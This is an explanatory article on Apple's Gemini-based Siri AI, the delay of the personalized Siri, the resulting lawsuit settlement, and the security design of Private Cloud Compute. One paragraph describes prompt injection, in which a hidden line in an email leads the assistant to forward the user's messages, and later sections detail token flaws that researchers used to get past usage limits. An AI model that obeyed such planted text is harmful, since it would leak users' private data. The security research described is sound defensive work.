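# Apple's use of Google's Gemini models for Siri and Apple Intelligence

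## What Siri, Apple Intelligence and Gemini are

On January 12, 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year collaboration to base Apple's next generation of AI models on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. The companies said in a joint statement (Google, 2026) that the new models would help power future Apple Intelligence features, including a more personalized version of Siri, Apple's voice assistant. Apple released the rebuilt assistant, renamed Siri AI, on September 14, 2026.

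Apple and Google compete in phones. The iPhone has 61.5 percent of the US market and Google's Android has 38.5 percent, according to Statcounter figures cited by AARP. The two companies have also long been partners in search, with Google as the default search engine in Apple's browser.

### Siri as Apple launched it

Siri began as an iPhone app from a start-up spun out of SRI International, a research institute in California. Apple bought the start-up in 2010 and built the assistant into the iPhone 4S, which went on sale in October 2011. In its press release, Apple (2011) called Siri "an intelligent assistant that helps you get things done just by asking". It mostly handled small, practical tasks. MacRumors' *Apple's Siri Turns Six* (2017) lists sending text messages, scheduling meetings, setting timers, placing calls and asking about the weather. The blog post *Is the AI Assistant Race lost?*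 (2023) reproduces a New York Times account of the launch, at which Scott Forstall, then Apple's head of software, asked Siri for the time in Paris and the meaning of "mitosis".

Speech recognition technology from the company Nuance first turned the user's speech into text. Siri then sorted the text into one of the kinds of request its engineers had provided for, such as a weather query, a reminder or a phone call, and picked out the details it needed, such as a name, time or place. Finally, it passed those details to the matching app or online service and read out the result. *Speech Is a Key Component of iPhone 4S* (Klie, 2011) illustrates the sorting step with two of Apple's examples. "Will I need an umbrella this weekend?" led to a weather forecast, although the question does not mention weather. "Remind me to call Mom when I get home" led to a reminder, with Siri looking up "Mom" in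 the address book.

Users could word a request in many ways, but it could lead only to a fixed set of actions. Engineers had connected the first Siri by hand to a list of sources: weather feeds, reviews of local businesses, the question-answering service WolframAlpha, and the phone's own calendar, contacts and music, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Apple intros new Siri ‘personal assistant’ for iPhone 4S* (2011). The same article cites the AI developer Ben Goertzel, who had tried a version from before Apple's release and thought it might be very useful for "a very limited set" of specific functions. That description stayed accurate for years, because each new ability required new engineering. When Apple opened Siri to other companies' apps in 2016, it allowed only a few categories, including messaging, payments, ride-hailing and internet calls. If a request fitted none of the categories,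 Siri usually ran a web search or apologized.

### What a language model changes

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its developers train it on enormous quantities of writing, after which it can respond to almost any request a person can put into words, including requests nobody planned for. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT showed this to the general public in late 2022. In March 2023 the New York Times wrote that Siri and the other voice assistants had squandered their lead.

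An assistant built on such a model uses it in place of the sorting step. The surrounding software usually gives the model a block of text containing the request, the conversation so far, any material from the device that may be relevant, and a description of the available actions. The model then outputs either an answer in ordinary language or a structured instruction, such as one to create a note with a given title and contents. Conventional software carries out the instruction and can send the result back to the model, which can then answer or give another instruction. One request can therefore lead to several steps across several apps, even if no engineer anticipated that sequence.

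Apple (2026) gave examples that show the difference when it announced Siri AI in June. A user can ask for the restaurant that a friend recommended in a message, which requires Siri to search personal messages by meaning. Someone who gets a text about a potluck dinner can discuss with Siri what to bring, then have it add a recipe to the Notes app. The first Siri could have created the note from dictated text, but it could not hold the discussion or access what was on the screen. According to eWeek's *WWDC26* (2026), Apple designed the new assistant to go beyond traditional voice commands.

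The model still relies on conventional software to find things and to act. Apple describes a "system orchestrator" that draws on Spotlight (the device's search index) and a component called App Toolbox. Siri can use personal context from other companies' apps only if their developers have integrated them with Spotlight.

The typical failure also changes. A command system usually makes it obvious when it cannot match a request to a command. A language model nearly always produces an answer, and a false answer can read as smoothly as a true one. These errors matter more when the assistant can also take actions, such as sending an email.

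### Foundation models and parameters

Training a capable language model from scratch is slow and expensive, so developers rarely do it for each task. They train one general model, called a foundation model, on broad data and then adapt it to many uses, such as summarizing, translating, answering questions and operating apps. Apple does the same, and calls its models the Apple Foundation Models (AFM). Apple says that all the models in the third generation, AFM 3, shared an initial foundation before they were specialized.

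A model consists mostly of parameters, which are numbers that training sets. A very small example is a formula that estimates an apartment's rent from its floor area:

rent = a × area + b

The formula has two parameters, *a* and *b*. To train it, a computer starts with arbitrary values, compares the formula's estimates with real rents, and adjusts *a* and *b* to reduce the error, repeating until the error stops falling. A language model is trained on the same principle, but it has billions of parameters, and the error is how badly it predicted the next piece of text. The model's abilities are spread across all of its parameters, and no single parameter holds a fact or rule that a person could read off.

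A model's parameter count is a rough measure of its size and an even rougher measure of its quality. Larger models tend to retain more facts and handle long or unusual problems better, but data and training methods also affect quality. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the chips that run these systems, reports that an earlier Apple model with about 3 billion parameters compared favorably with Google's Gemma-3-4B, which has about 4 billion.

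### Why some models run on the phone and others on servers

An on-device model runs on the user's phone, tablet or computer. A server model runs in a data center, and the device sends it requests over the internet. The choice between them depends mainly on memory. Parameters are commonly stored in 16 bits, or two bytes, so a model with 3 billion of them needs 6 gigabytes. That is a large share of a phone's working memory, which must also hold the operating system and open apps. Engineers therefore compress the parameters by storing each in fewer bits, which makes the model somewhat less accurate. At 4 bits per parameter, the same model needs 1.5 gigabytes, which a recent phone has room for, while a model with a trillion parameters would need 500 gigabytes. According to the survey, the practical limit at this level of compression is roughly 4 billion parameters for leading phones from Samsung,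 Google and Motorola in 2026.

Speed also limits how large a model a phone can run. With a conventional model, the phone has to read all the parameters from memory for each piece of text it produces. At 20 pieces a second, a 1.5-gigabyte model requires reading 30 gigabytes every second, which drains the battery and produces heat.

Designers can loosen these limits somewhat. Apple's most powerful on-device model of 2026 has 20 billion parameters, well above the usual ceiling. It can be this large because the device keeps all of them in storage and uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time. Even so, Apple offers the model only on its more capable devices, and iPads and Macs need at least 12 gigabytes of memory to run it.

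Phones can run language models partly because chips improved, but more because small models became good enough to be useful, according to the survey. An on-device model can work without a connection and without the user's data leaving the device. For harder work, such as long chains of reasoning or tasks with many steps, a server can run a much larger model across several processors with far more memory in total. However, somebody else's computer then has to process the request, which may contain private messages or photographs. To address this, Apple designed a server system called Private Cloud Compute so that nobody, including Apple, can keep or read the data. Apple Intelligence uses both on-device and server models. Apple's account of AFM 3 gives parameter counts for the two on-device models but not for the three server models.

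### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually larger one. Engineers call the larger model the teacher and the smaller one the student.

A large model is good at summarizing an email in one line for a phone's lock screen, but it is too big to fit on the phone. Engineers can have it summarize, say, a million emails on a server, and then train a small model to produce the same summaries from the same emails. The small model fits on the phone and may come close to the large one at this job, though it never becomes as capable overall.

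A more informative version of the method trains the student on the probabilities that the teacher computes for every possible next word at each step. For an email about a postponed meeting, the teacher might give "moved" 70 percent, "rescheduled" 25 percent and everything else the remaining 5. A finished summary would contain only the chosen word, "moved". The probabilities also show that "rescheduled" was a reasonable alternative, so the student learns more from each example. This version requires access to the teacher's internal probabilities, which a company does not normally share with outsiders, whereas the simpler version needs only the finished text.

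In either case, the student has its own parameters and can have a different design from the teacher's. After training, it runs without the teacher, so a phone that answers a question with a distilled model sends nothing to the teacher's owner. The student can, however, learn the teacher's mistakes and habits along with its skills.

### Apple Intelligence, the Gemini models and the Gemini app

Apple Intelligence is Apple's name for the generative AI features in its operating systems. These include tools for rewriting and proofreading text, summarizing notifications, generating images, and removing unwanted objects from photos. Siri AI is also part of Apple Intelligence. Apple announced Apple Intelligence in June 2024 and released the first features that October. The features run on the Apple Foundation Models and are free on recent devices.

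Google uses the name Gemini for two things. One is a family of AI models from Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, which Google announced in December 2023. The models handle text, images, audio and video, and range in size from versions small enough to run on a phone to ones that need a data center. Google builds them into its own products and sells other companies access to them through its cloud business.

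The other Gemini is a chatbot that Google launched in March 2023 as Bard and renamed in February 2024 after the models that by then ran it. It has an app and a website, and Google sets the rules for what it will and will not do. On Android phones, it can replace the older Google Assistant. iPhone owners can install it from the App Store, but it is separate from Siri. Lovejoy (2026), in *Siri AI is powered by Gemini models, but is not Gemini*, partly attributes the confusion to Google, which often drops the word "Assistant" and uses one name for both the models and the chatbot.

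The January 2026 agreement covers Google's Gemini models. Apple drew on them to make its own set of models, AFM 3, which it describes as "custom-built in collaboration with Google". Siri AI uses the AFM 3 models, but Apple designed the assistant itself. About a day after the June announcement, Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, said, "The amount of Google Assistant we use is none," according to MacDailyNews' *New Apple Foundation Models contain 'none' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026). The article adds that, by Federighi's account, Apple uses none of the Gemini models that Google deploys.

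That seems to conflict with the phrase "powered by Gemini", which Lovejoy and many others use. Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026) says more exactly that Apple used Gemini models in training the software behind Siri AI. If so, Gemini helped produce Apple's models but does not itself answer users' questions. Distillation would fit this description, although Apple's technical account does not use the word. Federighi had an obvious interest in stressing Apple's independence, but his claim is consistent with the joint statement, in which the companies said only that Apple's models would be "based on" Google's.

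Most of AFM 3 runs on Apple's own chips, either on the user's device or on servers. The largest model, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, runs on Nvidia processors in Google's cloud, under Apple's Private Cloud Compute system, but it is still an Apple model and has no connection to the Gemini app.

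## The personalized Siri promised in 2024 and its delay

Apple announced a Siri rebuilt around language models on June 10, 2024, at its annual developer conference. At the time, it planned to run the assistant on its own models. It released a few of the improvements that autumn and advertised the more ambitious ones, which it postponed in March 2025.

### What Apple showed in June 2024

Apple said the personalized Siri would draw on the user's own information, understand what was on the screen and act inside apps.

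Apple called the use of personal information "personal context". In its announcement, Apple (2024) gave the example "Play that podcast that Jamie recommended". Siri would find the episode whether Jamie had mentioned it in a text or an email. At the conference, Apple explained that Siri would use a "semantic index" of photos, calendar events, files, messages and emails. With such an index, a search for a podcast can turn up a message that reads "you have to hear this interview". In another example, Siri would find a photo of the user's driver's license, read the number off it and type it into a form.

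Apple's example of on-screen awareness was a text from a friend with his new address. The user says "Add this address to his contact card", and Siri has to work out from the screen which address and whose card the user means.

Siri was also meant to gain hundreds of new actions in apps from Apple and other companies, for requests such as "Send the photos from the barbecue on Saturday to Malia". To support these actions, Apple expanded App Intents, a framework that developers use to tell the operating system what their apps can do. Apple defined sets of actions in advance and trained and tested Siri on them, but developers still had to connect their apps themselves. If the photo editor Darkroom adopted the action for applying a filter, a user could say, "Apply a cinematic preset to the photo I took of Ian yesterday."

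Apple was vague about dates. It said Apple Intelligence would arrive as a beta that fall, with "some features" following over the next year, but did not list which. The main text mostly used the future tense for the three abilities, but a picture caption read "Siri can now take hundreds of new actions in and across apps". Axios' *AI may have just had its iPhone moment* (2024), published the next day, nonetheless separated the features by date. It listed writing tools, image generators and a somewhat more capable Siri for the fall, and answers based on the screen and on several apps for "the coming year".

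### What one demonstration required

In one demonstration, an Apple presenter planned to pick up a parent from the airport and asked Siri three questions in a row: "When is my mom's flight landing?", "What's our lunch plan?" and "How long will it take us to get there from the airport?" Siri took the flight details from an email, checked them against live flight tracking, found the lunch reservation in a text message and gave the travel time. Apple did not describe the software behind this in detail, but any system that answers the three questions has to do roughly the following:

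1. Turn the speech into text, and recognize that the first question calls for the user's own data and a live source, not a web search.
2. Identify "my mom" among the contacts, along with the email addresses and phone numbers she uses.
3. Find the email with the flight details, and choose the right flight if there are also a return leg, an older trip or a changed booking.
4. Extract the flight number and date, and look them up in a flight tracker.
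5. Work out that "our" in the second question means the user and the mother, and that the lunch is on the day of the flight.
6. Find the reservation in the text messages, and check that no later message moved it.
7. Work out that "there" in the third question means the restaurant, and that "the airport" is the one where the flight lands.
8. Find the restaurant's address, and request a route from the Maps app for the time when the two will be leaving.

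The old Siri could do the simpler parts of this list, such as requesting a route to a named place. The searches in steps 3 and 6 are much harder. A phone may hold tens of thousands of messages, far more than a model can process in one request, so the index has to pick out a few. If it misses the right email, the model either can't answer or bases its answer on the wrong one.

Each step also adds a chance of error. If each of the eight steps works 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, all eight work about 66 percent of the time (0.95⁸). Raising each step to 99 percent brings that to about 92 percent. When a step fails, Siri may give the arrival time of the wrong flight, and the user may not notice.

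### Selling the iPhone 16

The iPhone 16 went on sale on September 20, 2024. Apple marketed it as built for Apple Intelligence, but it launched without any Apple Intelligence features. Writing tools and notification summaries came in late October, and access to ChatGPT through Siri came in December.

Apple advertised the personalized Siri before it had a release date. PhoneArena's *This is how much eligible U.S. iPhone users might receive* describes a commercial titled "More Personal Siri", in which the actor Bella Ramsey sees a man waving at an event but can't remember his name. Ramsey asks Siri for the name of the person met at a certain café a couple of months earlier, and Siri supplies it in time for the greeting. As in the flight example, Siri uses personal context to answer, but the feature was not available to customers.

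The commercial later became evidence in a consumer lawsuit. In *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Approval*, the buyers' lawyers, Clarkson, Hart, Thompson and colleagues (2026), list it alongside keynote presentations, press releases and online videos. They also cite a Morgan Stanley survey in which an upgraded Siri was the Apple Intelligence feature that prospective iPhone buyers wanted most, though the lawyers had an incentive to pick the most favorable survey.

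The National Advertising Division, which reviews advertising for the Better Business Bureau's national organization, also examined Apple's claims. According to the lawyers, it found that "available now" gave the impression that the updated Siri came with the phone at launch. In April 2025 it recommended that Apple change or drop the claim. Apple said it disagreed with parts of the finding but would follow the recommendation, which was not binding.

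### The postponement and the change of leadership

On March 7, 2025, Apple said in a statement to John Gruber, who writes the Apple blog Daring Fireball, that the personalized Siri was taking longer than expected and that the company anticipated releasing it "in the coming year". In June, Apple's executives clarified that this meant 2026 rather than later in 2025. Apple also withdrew the Ramsey commercial.

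Gruber, usually sympathetic to Apple, responded a few days later with a harsh essay. He pointed out that the company had never shown journalists the features running on a device, even in a demonstration controlled by its own staff, and criticized himself for not emphasizing this more in June 2024.

At the time, John Giannandrea, Apple's senior vice president for machine learning and AI strategy, ran Siri. Apple had hired him in 2018 from Google, where he led search and artificial intelligence. On March 20, Bloomberg reported that Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, had lost confidence in Giannandrea's ability to turn research into products and had removed him from control of Siri. Mike Rockwell, who had led development of the Vision Pro headset, took over the assistant and reported to Craig Federighi, the head of software. Giannandrea stayed in charge of AI research and the underlying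 models.

On December 1, 2025, Apple announced that Giannandrea was stepping down and would retire in 2026. It also said it had hired Amar Subramanya as vice president of AI under Federighi. Subramanya had spent 16 years at Google, where he worked on the Gemini assistant. Apple thanked Giannandrea and did not link his departure to Siri. Press reports based on unnamed sources did, and the link is plausible because he had lost responsibility for Siri nine months earlier.

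### Why the first version failed

Apple explained the delay most fully in June 2025, when Federighi and the marketing chief, Greg Joswiak, gave a series of interviews. Federighi told Tom's Guide and TechRadar that Apple had planned two versions of the new Siri's software architecture. The first was working in time for the 2024 conference, and Apple was confident it could release it by December or, at worst, the following spring. Engineers spent months extending it to more app actions and improving its search. It got better, but Federighi said they concluded that more work on that design would never bring it up to Apple's standard. In the spring of 2025, Apple decided to switch to the second architecture and announced the delay.

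Federighi gave more detail at a staff meeting that August, according to Bloomberg, saying the first design had been a hybrid of two systems. One handled the commands Siri already supported, such as timers, and the other was built on a large language model. A hybrid protects the old features, which work quickly and predictably. But the software has to choose a system for each request, and many requests do not clearly belong to either. "Set a timer for as long as that recipe Anna sent me needs to bake" combines a simple command with a search of personal messages. If the request goes to the command system, that system cannot find the recipe. If it goes to the language model, the model also has to operate the timer, and the two systems have to keep track of the same conversation.

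Staff accounts gathered by reporters support Apple's explanation that quality was a problem. Bloomberg reported in March 2025 that Robby Walker, a senior director, called the delay ugly and embarrassing at a meeting of the Siri team. Walker said that the new features worked properly only between two-thirds and 80 percent of the time, and that the decision to advertise them had made matters worse. That success rate is too low for sending a message or telling someone when to be at an airport, though it may be tolerable for suggesting a recipe.

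The accounts differ more over what existed in June 2024. The Information reported in April 2025, citing former employees, that the conference demonstration surprised members of the Siri team because they had never seen working versions of those features. On their test devices, the only part of the new Siri switched on was the glowing light around the edge of the screen. The former employees also said Apple repeatedly changed its plans about whether to use small models on the phone, a large one on servers or both, and described friction between Giannandrea's group and Federighi's. Federighi and Joswiak denied that the demonstration was a mock-up. Federighi told the Wall Street Journal that Apple had filmed real software, with a real language model and real search.

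Both accounts could be true. A filmed demonstration only has to work once, with a prepared mailbox and questions chosen in advance, and a small group could have managed that without the rest of the team knowing. But Federighi was speaking while Apple faced lawsuits over this point, and some of the former employees may have had grievances against their old managers. Apple has not shown the first version running outside its own video, so it is unclear how finished that version was.

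Some outsiders suspected a security problem. The software developer Simon Willison suggested in March 2025 that Apple might be worried about prompt injection, an attack in which somebody hides instructions in text that a language model will read. For example, an email could contain a line telling the assistant to forward the user's latest messages to a stranger. A model that reads the email while looking for flight details may follow that line, because it receives both the email and the user's request as text. The personalized Siri would have been an attractive target because it could read private data and act on it. Willison presented this as a hunch, but Apple's executives gave reliability as the reason for the delay.

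Explaining the delay to journalists in June 2026, after Apple presented Siri AI, Rockwell said that Apple "tore [Siri] to the ground, rebuilt it from the ground up" (Christoffel, 2026, *Apple explains why Siri's major iOS 27 overhaul took so long*). That fits Federighi's account of a hybrid that Apple gave up. The second architecture of 2025 may still not be the one Apple released, because Apple had since looked for models outside the company and signed the agreement with Google. Neither executive's account makes clear how much of the 2025 work survived. The abilities changed little, and Apple again listed personal context and on-screen awareness among the main features when it introduced Siri AI.

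### The class action and the settlement

Peter Landsheft, an iPhone buyer, sued Apple in federal court in California on March 19, 2025, twelve days after the postponement. In July, lawyers combined his suit with seven similar ones into one class action. Clarkson and colleagues count 69 named plaintiffs and 54 legal claims under the consumer protection laws of nearly every state. The plaintiffs alleged that Apple had advertised a fully working Siri that did not exist, and that they would have paid less for their phones, or not bought them, had they known.

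Apple asked the court to dismiss the case in September 2025. It argued that the plaintiffs had not properly shown that they relied on the Siri advertising, that it had already delivered nearly two dozen other Apple Intelligence features, and that it had said from the start that features would arrive over time. The June 2024 announcement supports the last point, though the words "available now" are harder to reconcile with it.

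The two sides reached an agreement in principle on December 8, 2025, after a second day of mediation, while Apple's request was still pending. Apple had already begun handing over documents and continued to do so while the lawyers worked out the details. The buyers' lawyers reviewed tens of thousands of pages, including internal messages about the development and timing of the new Siri, and interviewed an Apple employee. Those records could help resolve the dispute over the 2024 demonstration, but with a settlement there would be no trial to make them public.

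The lawyers filed the settlement on May 5, 2026. Apple agreed to pay $250 million, none of which can go back to the company even if few people file claims. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that Apple had still not delivered the new Siri by then.

The settlement covers US residents who bought an iPhone 15 Pro, an iPhone 15 Pro Max or any iPhone 16 model in the United States between June 10, 2024, and March 29, 2025, other than for resale. That comes to about 37 million phones. Claimants must also state that when they bought the phone they expected one of the new Siri features, and that they did not receive that feature.

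The standard payment is $25 per phone, but it could fall if many people claim or rise to as much as $95 if few do. The lawyers plan to ask for up to $70 million in fees. After those fees and the other costs they estimate, about $174 million would remain, enough to pay $25 each for about 7 million phones, or 19 percent of those eligible. If the owners of all 37 million eligible phones claimed, they would get less than $5 a phone. In November 2026 the lawyers told the court that claimants would probably receive at least $61 per phone, according to MacRumors' *Siri AI Settlement* (2026). At that rate, the money would cover fewer than 3 million phones, so the lawyers evidently expect no claims for more than nine in ten eligible phones.

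Five of the named plaintiffs opposed the settlement. They argued that some buyers had much stronger claims than others and that the court should divide the class into groups. Judge Noël Wise of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed, reasoning that the promised Siri features were worth the same on every eligible phone. She gave preliminary approval on July 17, 2026. Her *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) states that the approval is neither a finding nor an admission that Apple did anything wrong.

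When claims opened, Scribner (2026) reported in *Here's how iPhone users can get up to $95* that buyers have until December 21, 2026, to file. Wise will consider final approval on February 24, 2027, and buyers will not receive payment until some months after that.

The settlement leaves Apple's shareholders free to pursue their own cases over the delay. In one, according to Fortune (2026), South Korea's National Pension Service leads investors who argue that the delay cost them billions of dollars in stock losses. In late November 2026, MacRumors reported that a Korean regulator was reviewing Apple's AI advertising for the iPhone 16.

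## How Private Cloud Compute worked on Apple's own servers

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) together with Apple Intelligence in June 2024 and put it into service that October. PCC processes private requests that need more computing power than a phone has. At first it ran only on servers that Apple had built around its own chips.

### Why an ordinary cloud service can read requests

Messaging services such as Apple's iMessage use end-to-end encryption, so only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys, and the company cannot read the messages it delivers. But a language model has to compute on the words of a request, so the server running it needs those words unencrypted. Although homomorphic encryption allows computing on encrypted data, it was still too slow for language models at this scale, according to Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a security firm's review of Apple's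 announcement.

Once a server has decrypted a request, the server's operator can usually read it. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the technical post that accompanied the announcement, describes several ways this can expose users' data even when the operator has no bad intent. Engineers tracing a fault may record thousands of requests as they pass through a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers. An administrator rescuing data from a failing server may copy users' data along with it. Criminals who steal an administrator's password get the same access. The operator can promise not to keep any data, but outsiders can't check, and a mistake in the next software update may cause the server to keep it anyway.

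Jonathan Mortensen, whose company Confident Security sells a similar service, explained Apple's approach in a 2025 talk, which AI Engineer published as *The Unofficial Guide to Apple’s Private Cloud Compute*. Wherever it could, Apple tried to enforce restrictions technically instead of relying on staff to follow rules, for example by removing the program that lets administrators log in to a server instead of telling them not to log in.

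### The five requirements

Apple set five requirements for the system:

1. Stateless computation: the server uses the data in a request only to answer that request and keeps none of it afterwards, not even in logs.
2. Enforceable guarantees: technical limits protect the data, and the protection does not depend on outside components whose behavior is hard to analyze.
3. No privileged runtime access: Apple's staff have no special way into a running server, even during a serious outage.
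4. Non-targetability: an attacker cannot go after one chosen person's data without attacking the system broadly, which somebody would probably notice.
5. Verifiable transparency: outside researchers can inspect the software and confirm that the servers handling real requests run that same software.

According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the same five apply to the servers in Google's data centers that the company added in 2026.

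Apple wrote a stripped-down operating system for its Private Cloud Compute servers, based on parts of iOS and macOS. Apple left out remote login, debugging tools and general-purpose logging, so that only a fixed set of measurements can leave a server. When a server starts, it accepts only software that Apple has signed, and nobody can add code while it is running. A separate processor called the Secure Enclave, which iPhones also have, protects the encryption keys.

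After each answer, the software deletes the data from that request, and the system regularly clears and reuses the memory involved. Both steps depend on Apple having written the software correctly. The Secure Enclave provides a stronger safeguard for the disk by encrypting it with random keys that it replaces at every restart and never saves, so a restart makes anything left on the disk unreadable.

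### The path of one request

When a user asks the Mail app to summarize a long email exchange, a background program on the device determines whether a local model can do it. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan et al., 2026) found that a Mac running macOS 15.4 proofread and rewrote text locally but used PCC to summarize it, turn it into a table or suggest a reply to an email. The Mac did not show the user whether it had used a local model or PCC, and Apple offered no setting to allow only local models.

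If the job needs a server, the device must first prove that it is allowed to use one. PCC is free, so Apple has to keep outsiders out and limit heavy use. It does this with anonymous tokens, because an ordinary login would attach a name to every request. The device identifies itself once to an identity service and receives a long-lived token, which Apple calls a token-granting token. It later exchanges this with a different service for a batch of one-time tokens, and uses one for each request. Mortensen compares the system to an arcade, where a customer buys coins at the counter and the machines accept any valid coin without a record of who bought it.

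This relies on a blind signature, which lets Apple sign a token without seeing it. In a simplified example, all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 33. Apple signs a number by raising it to the 7th power, an exponent only Apple knows. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the 3rd power, which gives back the original number.

- The device wants a signature on its token, the number 5. It picks a random number, 2, and sends Apple 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves a remainder of 7.
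- Apple signs the 7. Since 7⁷ = 823,543, which leaves 28, Apple returns 28.
- The device divides by its random number and gets 14. That is a valid signature on 5, because 14³ = 2,744, which leaves 5.

Apple has handled only 7 and 28, so when a device later presents 5 and 14, Apple can confirm that the signature is genuine but cannot tell which customer received it. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, so outsiders cannot work out the secret exponent. This step stops Apple, or an intruder in its systems, from using login records to build a history of one person's requests.

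The device's internet address could still reveal who the user is, so traffic after the initial identification passes through a relay run by another company (Cloudflare, according to AI Engineer). That company can see the address but cannot read the request, while Apple's servers receive the request without the address. The protection fails if the two companies combine their records.

Next, a load balancer selects a small group of servers that are ready to run the right model. It has no information about the user, so an attacker who controls it cannot steer a chosen person's requests to a compromised server. Each server provides an attestation, a statement signed by its hardware that contains digital fingerprints of its software and a public encryption key. The device checks that Apple has certified the hardware and that the fingerprints match a release in a public log. If either check fails,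 it sends that server nothing. This blocks both impostor machines and genuine servers running altered software, such as a version that secretly copies requests.

The device then encrypts the request so that only the servers that passed can decrypt it. The matching private keys cannot leave the servers' Secure Enclaves, so the load balancers and other equipment along the way cannot decrypt the email. An attacker who took over a single server could decrypt only a small share of all requests.

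Finally, a gateway checks the one-time token, and one of the servers decrypts the request, checks the token-granting token, runs the model and returns the encrypted summary. The server then deletes the email and the summary, so someone who breaks in a week later should find neither. A later version of Apple's documentation, captured by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' documents, also lists an agent for longer conversations with "bounded cross-request state". Some data must therefore be kept between requests, since a follow-up question makes no sense without the one before it.

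Trail of Bits pointed out that the system can strip identifying information from the routing data but not from the text the model has to process. The email about the appointment, for example, probably contains the patient's name.

### The public log and the research tools

A fingerprint identifies a program but doesn't show whether it is safe, so the log links each fingerprint to software that researchers can download and examine. Apple can add entries but cannot remove or change one without detection, because the log combines the fingerprints of all its entries, pair by pair, into a single fingerprint. Changing an old entry would change that final value. Users' devices would refuse to connect to a malicious version, even one that ran for only a day, unless Apple had left a permanent public record of it.

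Apple promised to publish the software itself within 90 days of the log entry, or once a relevant update is out, whichever comes first. Until then, devices can send requests to a release that nobody outside Apple has been able to inspect. The log still works as a deterrent during this period, because Apple knows that researchers will eventually get the same program and can show what it did.

Apple gave some auditors and researchers early access to its research tools, then opened them to everyone on October 24, 2024, according to AppleInsider's *Apple offers Private Cloud Compute up for a security probe*. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes a technical guide and a Virtual Research Environment, which runs the server software in a simulated machine on a Mac. Researchers can use the environment to check the log, download each release, send requests to demonstration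 models, and modify the software to see how it responds.

Apple also published source code, the human-readable form of a program, for a few important components. One creates and checks attestations, and another filters the logs that leave a server. Reviewers at Trail of Bits had asked exactly what those logs could contain, and the published code partly answered their question.

Apple also offers rewards for flaws, up to a maximum of $1 million for a remote attack that runs the attacker's own code with any permissions. It offers up to $250,000 for access to users' request data outside the protected servers, or $150,000 if the attacker needs a privileged position in the network. Amir (2026) reports in *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability* that Apple has since paid $150,000 to Drinor Selmanaj, founder of the security firm Sentry, for a flaw in PCC.

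### The independent analysis of May 2026

Dittmar and colleagues, at the Hasso Plattner Institute in Potsdam and the Technical University of Darmstadt, published the first independent study of how Apple's devices use PCC. Apple has released only part of the source code, so they wanted to check whether the software on iPhones and Macs follows the published design.

Dittmar and colleagues turned off the security protections on a Mac mini to watch the background programs exchange data while the Notes app summarized a text. They confirmed on a special research iPhone that iOS works the same way. To test the servers, they edited the tokens stored on the Mac and observed which requests still went through. They also built a chat program that sent PCC their own questions, something Apple does not offer. They report making more than 40,000 requests in total.

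Their main finding, that the devices do use the published protocol, favors Apple. They also found no sign that earlier requests affected later answers. Their chat program deliberately left out previous questions, so any trace of them in a reply would have suggested that a server had stored them. The test could not detect a server that saved requests without using them in an answer.

The handling of tokens was less careful than Apple's documents suggested:

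- A one-time token worked between two and five times before the servers rejected it.
- A Mac could use tokens from another Mac, although Apple's documentation said that the servers check whether a one-time token came from the accompanying token-granting token.
- The servers accepted token-granting tokens with a blank signature. The published source code contains a check for this, but it seems to have been switched off.
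- A device could obtain six token-granting tokens in a row before hitting a limit.

These weaknesses mainly undermine Apple's control over who uses the service and how much. The researchers, for example, got past the daily limits by collecting more than 60 token-granting tokens from devices in their lab. An attacker still needs valid one-time tokens, and the servers rejected expired ones.

Each one-time token contains a number that the device calculates from its token-granting token and a random value called a salt. Anyone who has both tokens and the salt can confirm that the two tokens belong together, and can therefore recognize other requests made with the same token-granting token. Apple sends all three only to the server that processes the request, so an attacker would have to compromise that server first. The tokens would then show that several requests came from one device but wouldn't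 identify its owner, though the content of the requests might.

Dittmar and colleagues reported the flaws to Apple before publishing. Apple thanked them and clarified its documentation, but did not change the protocol or the checks.

They also used their chat program to measure the model's quality. On MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the model scored below Apple's published results when they used the question format from Apple's 2024 tests. It came closer when they asked it to reason step by step. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview beat it by 16.7 to 22.8 percent. The model did not change between December 2025 and early March 2026, so Apple had not replaced it in the weeks after the agreement with Google. These results don't measure the quality of the models Apple introduced that June.

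The study has limits that Apple could remove. Apple's builds are not reproducible, meaning that researchers cannot compile the published source code into the exact program Apple distributes. They have to work backwards from the finished program, which lacks the labels that would make it easier to follow. Somebody who read only the source code would have wrongly concluded that the servers rejected the blank signatures. The researchers could also judge the live servers only from their responses.

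### Where users still have to trust Apple

The hardware checks require trusting Apple, because attestation relies on cryptographic keys that, as Trail of Bits noted, Apple effectively owns. If Apple certified a machine that secretly copied data, a user's device would accept it. Apple photographs the components at the factory, fits each server with a tamper switch, and inspects it again at the data center with an outside observer present. Apple has also commissioned an independent audit of its controls over this process. These measures make it harder for an employee or supplier to introduce a compromised server, but they give less protection if Apple itself decides to do so.

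The chips may have flaws too. Trail of Bits had earlier found one, called LeftoverLocals, that let an attacker read another user's language-model output if both were using the same graphics processor. Apple's M2 chip was still vulnerable in June 2024. Non-targetability reduces this risk, because an attacker would have trouble getting onto the same server as a particular victim.

Apple also writes the software on the user's device that performs all the checks. An update could weaken those checks, and most users would not notice. Researchers can reverse-engineer the new version, as Dittmar and colleagues did with iOS 26.2, but that takes time and specialist skill.

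Even when every check works, the checks show only which program is running, not whether it keeps users' data private. Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, demonstrated this with a small model of the system on their own computers. Their study concerned a newer Apple feature that sends photographs to PCC to certify that they are genuine. They set up two servers that processed photographs in the same way, and entered the software of both in a simulated public log. One server also secretly saved data from each picture. Across 27 photographs, both servers passed the attestation and log checks and returned identical files.

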